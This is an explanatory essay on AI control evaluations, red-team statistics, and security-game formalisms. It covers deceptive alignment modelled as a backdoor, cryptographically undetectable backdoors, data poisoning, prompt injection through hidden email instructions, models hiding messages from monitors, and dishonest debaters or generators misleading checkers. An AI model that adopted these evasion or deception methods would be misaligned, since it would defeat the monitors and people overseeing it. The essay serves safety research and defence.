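*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the same principle to defences for image classifiers. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh each time can qualify, but a single random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The red team in a control evaluation may likewise know everything about the safeguards except the outcome of their next random choice.

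Developers usually respond to a bad result by changing the safeguards. Running the same policy again then shows only whether the changes fixed that failure, so the red team has to study the new version and choose a policy again. Carlini and colleagues think testing a defence only with attacks designed for other defences is of very limited use.

UK AISI's alignment team has outlined a related test in which the attacker moves first. The red team gives a model misaligned goals, using any training data and methods it likes within a limit on computing power. The developers then apply their alignment method without knowing what the red team did, so they can't tailor it to the attack. The score depends on how much of the planted behaviour survives. This tests a way of training models, whereas a control evaluation tests the safeguards around a model that is already misbehaving.

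### What limits the attacker

If F(s, π) is how often safeguards s fail when the model follows policy π, the developers would like to know

max over π in Π of F(s, π),

where Π is the set of policies they want to guard against. Adversarial training also looks for a maximum, but it holds the model still and varies the input. A control evaluation varies the model's policy.

The test's assumptions depend on which policies Π contains. If it contained every conceivable policy, one of them would break the company's encryption immediately, and hardly any safeguards could pass. Developers therefore limit Π to policies the model could carry out with the abilities they assume it has. Shah and colleagues add that the designers of a control evaluation must justify what they allow each side to do and which other AI models they trust.

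The red team's skill is another, unintended limit on the test. The team can test only the policies it thinks of and can implement, which may be a small part of Π.

Neither limit comes with a hardness assumption. Getting past the safeguards wouldn't require a red team to solve a famous problem, so if the red team fails, other people's failure to solve such a problem is no further evidence that the safeguards work.

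Researchers also disagree about whether tests should limit an attacker's computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) rejects artificial limits, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Schwinn and colleagues want tests to account for computing effort, since real attackers have to pay for it. These positions are compatible if the limit is based on an attacker someone actually expects and set well above the computation that attacker is likely to use.

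### Two sets of safeguards and four policies

Suppose developers must choose between two sets of safeguards, A and B. Their red team has tried three policies but never thought of policy 4. The invented figures below show how often each set of safeguards fails.

| Safeguards | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Average of 1–3 | Worst of 1–3 | Policy 4 (untried) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 20% | 7.7% | 20% | 20% |
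| B | 8% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 40% |

On the three policies tried, A has the better average and B the better worst case. The average is a poor guide because it depends on which policies the red team happened to include. If the team had also tried a near-copy of policy 3 and got the same results, A's average would have risen to 10.75% and B's to 9.25%, making B better on both measures without any change to the safeguards. The worst cases would have stayed the same. A model trying to get past the safeguards also has no reason to pick a policy at random from the red team's list.

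So the developers choose B, expecting it to fail at most 10% of the time. But it fails 40% of the time against policy 4, and A would have been the better choice.

Trying another policy can raise the worst failure rate found but never lower it, so that rate is only a lower bound on the true worst case. Comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which true worst case is higher. The test showed that some policy makes A fail 20% of the time. To be sure that B is better in the worst case, the developers would also need to know that no policy makes B fail that often, which they can't establish by trying a list of policies.

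This kind of reversal has happened with image classifiers. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) retested several defences with stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, a defence called PixelDefend had seemed to keep a classifier 75% accurate under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training. Against the stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while adversarial training showed no comparable drop. Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity" to mean the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss a particular attacker finds. In the table, B's obscurity is at least 30 percentage points. They suggest asking whether a test would have found the failures if there were any.

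The lower bound also assumes that the developers know each failure rate exactly. In practice they estimate it from a limited number of runs, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If ten policies each had a true failure rate of 10% and the red team ran each one 100 times, the highest measured rate would typically be around 15%. The team can correct for this by estimating that policy's rate again from new runs, but extra runs of policies 1 to 3 would give no information about policy 4.

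A fair comparison also requires the red team to try equally hard against both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's results can depend heavily on its members, their instructions and the number of attack rounds. If the team spent three weeks on A and one on B, its lower success rate against B might reflect only the two missing weeks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when a red team's success rate counts as a measurement of a system's safety.

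### What a red-team result licenses one to conclude

If the red team succeeds, the developers know that the safeguards have a weakness, at least under the test conditions. A failure is much less conclusive. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report the results of control evaluations to regulators, and calls the success rate "a direct measure of how much real opportunity remains" for a model to misbehave. That is true of the policies the red team tried, but an untried policy may offer far more opportunity.

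Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because an acceptable system would produce that result nine times as often as an unsafe one. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance that it is unsafe at 10%.

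A red team that beats nearly every system is much less informative. If it succeeded 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 85% of the time against acceptable ones, a failure would lower the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Five failures in a row would lower them by a factor of 7.6, still less than one failure by the more discriminating team would.

To estimate the 90% figure, the developers can run the same red team against a reference system they know is unsafe. Kaur finds that AI companies often build such systems but almost never publish how often the red team beats them. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were strong or the red team was weak. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate, because someone first has to know a system is acceptable.

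Developers can also easily overcount the evidence. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has completed one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires someone to start again without access to the first expert's work. If five independent campaigns all fail, the developers can be 95% confident only that the next campaign of the same kind has less than a 45% chance of success. They would need 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%, and even then the limit would not apply to a more skilful red team.

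### Weak red teams, artificial settings and pessimism

The red team may be less capable than the model it stands in for. Delaney and colleagues warn that it becomes much harder to argue that safeguards are sufficient once models exceed human ability, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity.

Developers can compensate by giving the red team advantages that a real model wouldn't have. The team can also use the model's own abilities by retraining it. Both help, but nobody knows how large an advantage would make up for a given gap in ability. A model might also hold back during a test. Kaur points out that a red team's record against a cooperative reference system would then overstate its skill against the real target. If a model is far more capable than its testers, finding no problems would be weak evidence of safety.

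Artificial settings are a problem for all safety tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. A control evaluation partly avoids this problem because the red team chooses the model's policy, so the test doesn't rely on the model behaving as it would unobserved.

But the safeguards may still perform differently in real use. Kaur describes the extreme case, where all the failures occur in situations that are very rare in the test and very common in use. A clean test therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use without a justified assumption connecting test results to real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing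 tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

Others may find the exercise too pessimistic, since the real model might never adopt the worst policy. Suppose developers are sure the model will follow one of the first three policies in the table, and think policies 1 and 2 equally likely. A then has the lower expected failure rate unless the probability of policy 3 is above about 41%. Developers with good evidence for such probabilities should use them. Without that evidence, they may assume the worst for any of several reasons.

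Looking for the worst case can be useful even if the model isn't trying to cause harm. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker can't make a system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance.

A test's assumptions can be too pessimistic, however. If the red team has enough advantages to beat every possible set of safeguards, its success doesn't help developers choose between them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts with deliberately cautious assumptions and describes how developers could relax some of them with extra work. Developers whose safeguards pass under the cautious assumptions can skip that work. If the safeguards fail, developers can check whether the failure depends on an assumption more cautious than the evidence requires.

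## Can an alignment failure be written as a security game?

A control evaluation tests safeguards only against the policies a red team tried, while a proof about a security game covers every attacker the rules allow. Some researchers have therefore tried to describe AI failures as security games. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) presents a game designed with deceptive alignment in mind. In March 2026, a group of cryptographers and security researchers published games meant for AI systems in general.

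### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

A backdoor changes a model's behaviour on a particular input, the trigger, and leaves it almost the same everywhere else. Usually someone plants it on purpose. An attacker might slip doctored examples into the training data so that a chatbot drops its safeguards for anyone who types a secret password. A deceptively aligned model would follow a similar pattern.

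*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (Hilton, 2024), a post from the Alignment Research Center, compares deceptive alignment to a backdoor attack. The aligned model corresponds to the original model, the deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored one, and any sign that training is over corresponds to the trigger. Since nobody plants the change in a deceptively aligned model, the analogy treats the training process as the attacker. Hilton describes this as a worst-case assumption about training, so it doesn't depend on whether gradient descent is really an adversary.

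In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed that a defender may be unable to tell whether a model has a backdoor by inspecting it. They planted a backdoor in a simple kind of model so that, if learning with errors is hard, no efficient inspector can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with full access to its parameters. Christiano and colleagues therefore give the defender an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input, and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger. A developer could do the same with a monitor that checks each input while the model is in use.

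### The game, move by move

The game takes place within a fixed class of functions, such as all those that neural networks of a certain size can compute. Each function answers 0 or 1 to every input. (A language model's output is also a string of bits, and ARC suggests reading it one bit at a time.) The rules set a tolerance, ε, for how often the backdoored function may disagree with the original. The defender commits to a detection method, and the game then runs as follows:

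1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses an original function f from the class and a probability distribution from which inputs will come.
2. The referee draws the trigger, x*, at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
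5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins on heads and rejecting wins on tails. The defender also wins on tails if f* breaks the rules in step 3.

The defender gets a complete description of the function but isn't told which of the two it is. It can also draw as many random inputs as it likes, along with the function's outputs on them. Guessing wins half the time. If some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, the class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ.

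These rules cover all four parts of an adversary model. The attacker wants to get the trigger past the defender, knows the defender's method in advance, has unlimited computing power, and must succeed more often than δ to count as breaking the defence. The tolerance restricts the attacker to functions close to the original function, just as the limit on pixel changes restricted attackers of image classifiers to inputs close to the original picture.

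### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could also choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender would then have no basis for deciding which function was the original and which was backdoored. Christiano and colleagues break this symmetry by requiring the attacker to have a method that works for a randomly chosen trigger.

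The timing of the draw matters too. Suppose every function in the class is a password checker, which answers 1 to a single password and 0 to everything else, and all inputs are equally likely. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, it could pick the checker whose password is x*, and then use a checker with some other random password as f*. The two functions disagree on only two inputs. The unusual output at x* would then be in f, and the attacker would have removed it to make f*. Whether the coin landed heads or tails, the defender would receive a checker with a random password and an unrelated input, so no detection method could do better than a coin flip.

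Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f before the trigger is drawn. The random trigger is then almost certainly not f's password, so f returns 0 on it and f* must return 1. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 will almost never be wrong.

### VC dimension and the main theorem

As with the Rejectron algorithm, the result depends on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. The password checkers have dimension 1 because they can label any one input 0 or 1, but no checker labels two different inputs 1. For neural networks, ARC gives the number of parameters as a rough guide to the dimension.

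Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any defender can achieve is about

1 − c × d × ε,

and never less than one half, which guessing achieves. The constant c is at most 15, and for large d it is at least about one half.

For a class of dimension 1,000, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time if the backdoored function may disagree with the original on one input in a million. If it may disagree on one in a thousand, no defender can win more than 50.05% of the time. At one in ten thousand, the theorem only narrows the best possible win rate to between 50% and 95%.

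In the attack at one in a thousand, the attacker takes 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, makes them equally likely, and labels them at random to get f. To make f*, it flips only the trigger's label. A random set of labels is still random after one is flipped, so the defender can only guess.

When the chance that f* and the original function f disagree on a random input is at most one in a million, the defender tries to predict f's answer on the given input and rejects if the function it received answers differently. It draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and applies a learning method that errs on a new input at most about 0.5% of the time. If it received f*, some labels may be misleading, but the chance that the sample includes any input on which f* and f disagree is at most 20%.

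The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so that the clean samples outweigh the spoiled ones. With enough repetitions, the defender is wrong at most about 1% of the time when the coin lands heads and 2% when it lands tails, or 1.5% on average.

With a tolerance of one in a thousand, the defender would have to cut each sample to about 200 inputs to keep the same chance of avoiding disagreements. A sample of that size is far too small to learn a function from a class of dimension 1,000.

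### Defenders with limited computing power

The learning method in that theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders that must run in polynomial time. Some classes are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning that an efficient program can study random labelled examples and, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small share of inputs. For these classes, learning and voting gives an efficient defence.

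Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree checks the bits of an input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the tolerance is just under one in 100 million. The defender can then win at least 99% of the time by rejecting any input that reaches its leaf after the tree has checked 14 or more different bits.

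Fewer than 1 in 10,000 random inputs reach a given leaf at that depth. The tree has only 100 leaves, so an ordinary input ends at one of these rare leaves less than 1% of the time. The trigger usually ends at a common leaf in the original tree. In that case it must end at a rare leaf in the backdoored tree, because otherwise the two trees would disagree on more inputs than the rules allow. This defence runs the tree only once and looks at how it reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic.

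For general circuits, however, they prove that efficient defence is impossible under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. The attacker can then plant a backdoor that changes the circuit's output only on the trigger, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. According to ARC, circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so the result applies to a class rich enough to include modern AI. As with the factors of RSA-2048, computational hardness protects the bad behaviour. If one of the assumptions turned out to be false, the proof would fail, but that would not provide a defence.

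### Where the analogy fails

The theorem about learning and voting initially seems to offer a defence against deceptive alignment. If a deceptively aligned model disagreed with an aligned one often enough to defeat this defence, the two would probably also disagree often during training, and training would remove the difference. ARC therefore considers it reasonable to assume a small tolerance, which puts deceptive alignment within the range where defence is possible.

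But the team doubts that the defence would carry over to deceptive alignment. It works by retraining on random samples, which are unlikely to include a randomly drawn trigger. A deceptively aligned model's trigger instead depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. Retraining also uses much the same process that produced the deceptive model, so the new models might be deceptive too and vote the same wrong way. Other searches for a more "normal" function near the given one could have the same problem, because training may normally favour deceptive alignment.

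This objection seems right to me only for the learning defence, and the team is more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If developers could spot the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, they wouldn't need the trigger to be random. But there are few examples of such defences, and some natural ideas fail. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. When the inputs are random, each gate in the second formula still receives every possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender who watched for unusual signals at individual gates would miss the backdoor.

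The impossibility theorem also carries over imperfectly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographically scrambled circuit, but trained networks are already hard to read, which may be enough to hide a backdoor in practice. However, the attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily find the trigger. Hilton concludes that developers should watch the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor goes in. A later version of the game might require the attacker to show the defender its computations or to work with limited computing power.

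*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can't choose the backdoored function directly. They can only label training examples as triggers or non-triggers, and training then determines the function. The training procedure is therefore a way to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run it to recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

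Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%. The models had memorised most of their training examples without finding the rule.

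This gives some reason to doubt that training on ordinary data would produce a cryptographically hidden trigger. But it doesn't give developers a defence against deceptive alignment, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and developers who suspect that a model will misbehave after training don't have any. Such a model also wouldn't have learned its trigger from labelled examples of misbehaviour.

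### Games for AI systems in general

The games from March 2026 apply to any system that learns from data and then answers prompts, including chatbots and agents. Their designers call such a system an AIOracle. They begin with a completeness game, which tests whether the system works when nobody tampers with it:

1. The system trains on data sampled from the world.
2. A program that hasn't seen the trained model writes a prompt and a context. The context contains whatever else the model reads, such as the developer's instructions, a document or the output of a tool.
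3. The model produces a result.
4. The harm predicate, φ, takes the prompt, the context and the result, and gives 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it isn't.

The system is p-complete if, for every efficient program that writes the prompt and context, the result is acceptable with probability at least p. What this report calls the harm predicate also covers usefulness. For example, if someone asks when their next meeting is, the answer "the one after your current meeting" is correct and harmless but fails because it isn't useful.

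In the security game, an attacker writes the prompt and tries to get an unacceptable result. The game's designers can also grant the attacker any combination of four powers: seeing the model's parameters, changing the training data, writing the context, and sending trial prompts to the finished model. These powers cover many familiar attacks. For example, an attacker can write part of the context by hiding instructions in an email that an agent will summarise, or change the training data to plant a backdoor. Trivial wins don't count, so an attacker who trains the model to say that elephants can fly doesn't win by asking it whether they can.

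The attacker's advantage is

P(the attacker wins) − (1 − p).

As in cryptography, the attacker's advantage is how far its success rate exceeds a baseline, which here is the failure rate that the completeness game allows. If a system is 0.98-complete, the baseline is 0.02, so an attacker who gets an unacceptable result 30% of the time has an advantage of 0.28.

A small advantage over the baseline is reassuring only if p is also high. The completeness game is supposed to have no attacker, but it allows any efficient program to write the prompt, including one that always types a well-known jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards). If that jailbreak works 90% of the time, p can't be higher than 0.1. An attacker who succeeds 95% of the time then has an advantage of only 0.05.

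Writing the requirements down can reveal conflicts between them. One way to protect training data is to require that nobody can tell from the finished model which of two versions of a single example it was trained on. Suppose a model learns from n labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs, and no attacker has an advantage greater than η at guessing the version. If someone swaps the labels one at a time, each swap can change the model's behaviour only slightly, yet after n swaps an accurate model should call every cat a dog and every dog a cat. The model's accuracy therefore can't exceed 1/2 + nη. With 10,000 pictures and η at one in a million, that limit is 51%. With η at one in ten thousand, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing, so accuracy conflicts with privacy of cryptographic strength but not with every weaker form.

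### Combining a generator and a checker

The main theorem concerns systems made of two models. A generator writes a reply, and a checker decides whether to let it through. The generator is responsible for one requirement, such as being helpful, and the checker for another, such as avoiding harm. If the two models are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, and no attacker has an advantage above ε₁ against the first or ε₂ against the second, then the combined system's completeness p is at least

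p₁ + p₂ − 1,

and an attacker's advantage against it is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + p − p₁ − p₂ + 1.

In effect, the failure rates add. If both models are 0.99-complete and both advantages are at most 0.01, the combined system gives an acceptable result at least 98% of the time in the completeness game, and an attacker wins at most 4% of the time.

The proof is a reduction, since it turns an attacker on the whole system into attackers on its parts. But it relies on the assumption that both models are already secure, whereas the worked example from cryptography relied on the difficulty of a problem that many people had tried and failed to solve.

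The theorem also requires that an empty reply count as acceptable whenever the checker is right to block the original. Otherwise, a generator could give a helpful but harmful answer to every question, and a checker could correctly block them all. Both would meet their own requirements, but the combined system would never answer anything.

Other cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a filter that uses much less compute than the model can't reliably catch harmful content in general, so a good filter may need a lot of compute.

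### Who decides the winner, and who attacks?

The designers of these games say that nobody can implement the harm predicate. No program decides, for every prompt and context, whether a reply is correct, useful and harmless. If one did, developers could use it as a filter. The referee therefore has no procedure for deciding who won, unlike the referee in the chosen-plaintext game.

The theorem about combining models still applies to any predicate, but no one can calculate p for a real chatbot from the definition. Human raters could estimate p from a sample, but they would face the same disagreements about harmful output that have troubled research on language-model attacks. For a narrow task, developers may be able to write a predicate that a program can check, such as a rule that an agent must never send email outside the company, but the guarantee would then cover only that rule.

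The attacker in these games is also someone other than the model, such as a user, an outsider who controls a web page, or someone who supplies training data. The designers classify harm from the model's own shortcomings as a safety problem and reserve "security" for harm caused by malicious people. Misbehavior without an attacker can affect the completeness score, but only if the program that writes the prompts happens to trigger it.

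The completeness and security games can completely miss a failure like that of Christiano's model, which waits for the factors of RSA-2048. Until someone publishes the factors, the model could get a perfect score in the completeness game and give the attacker no advantage in the security game, even if the attacker can see the whole model.

The designers also want the generator to cooperate by writing code with enough structure and documentation for the checker to verify what the code will do. This is reasonable to ask of a helpful model, but a deceptively aligned generator might document its code misleadingly, and the checker would have to notice.

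### Open questions at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has turned several of these gaps into research problems. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, AISI asks for better definitions of defence against backdoors, conditions under which defence is possible, and results on whether further training can remove a backdoor. It also repeats Christiano and colleagues' open question of whether some natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Their candidate is the class of shallow circuits, which have only a few layers of gates. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can learn this class, but nobody knows whether it is efficiently defendable. If it is, the defence will have to use a method other than retraining the model.

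Several questions are about whether the worst cases from cryptography could arise in real models. The undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and her co-authors planted in 2022 needs a network with a special structure built on the cosine function. AISI asks whether such backdoors can be planted in more ordinary networks. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* proposes modelling a network as a small circuit that calls subprocesses nobody fully understands. Most encryption needs large circuits, so backdoors might be easier to find in a network modelled this way.

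A model might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which would defeat a monitor that reads its output. Methods of doing this with cryptographic guarantees usually need far deeper circuits than a language model uses in its internal processing, and AISI says it is unclear whether a network could learn them or whether gradient descent would encourage it to. The agenda includes finding limits on how much a model can hide, and ways to turn a weak sign of hidden messages into firm evidence.

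### Debate with a dishonest AI

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI models argue about the answer to a question and a person judges the outcome. The attacker in this setting can be one of the models. The theory borrows from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a checker with much less computing power. A good protocol has completeness, which here means that an honest debater can win when its claim is true. It also has soundness, so a dishonest debater can't win with a false claim, except perhaps rarely.

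Early debate protocols let debaters break a hard question into easier ones until a person could judge what was left. A dishonest debater could exploit this by breaking an easy question into hard parts, so that its opponent knew there was a mistake but couldn't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true. The dishonest debater then has to show that one of those estimates is wrong, and loses if neither side can find the mistake. An early version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the coauthors found and fixed by changing a definition.

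That protocol guarantees only that each dishonest debater has some opponent who beats it on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a single strategy that beats every dishonest debater with high probability on each question. Cryptographers made the same improvement when they required one scheme to resist every attacker.

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical method is sound because two thirds of the published papers on it support it, and both sides have agreed that a majority settles it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent Bob then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false claim by checking one random paper from her two thirds. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false claim could decide the result, and Bob might have to check all 50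 to find it. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

If each paper's claims need similar arguments, the debate continues level by level. With three levels, Bob catches a lie at least 1 time in 64, so repeating the debate 300 times catches one about 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging up to 970,000 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

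True claims can still lose if every available argument for them is too sensitive. People can play this game because a human judge replaces the harm predicate, but the theorems assume that the judge answers the final questions correctly. A dishonest debater could steer the argument towards questions that people tend to get wrong, and AISI lists this kind of systematic human error among debate's unsolved problems.
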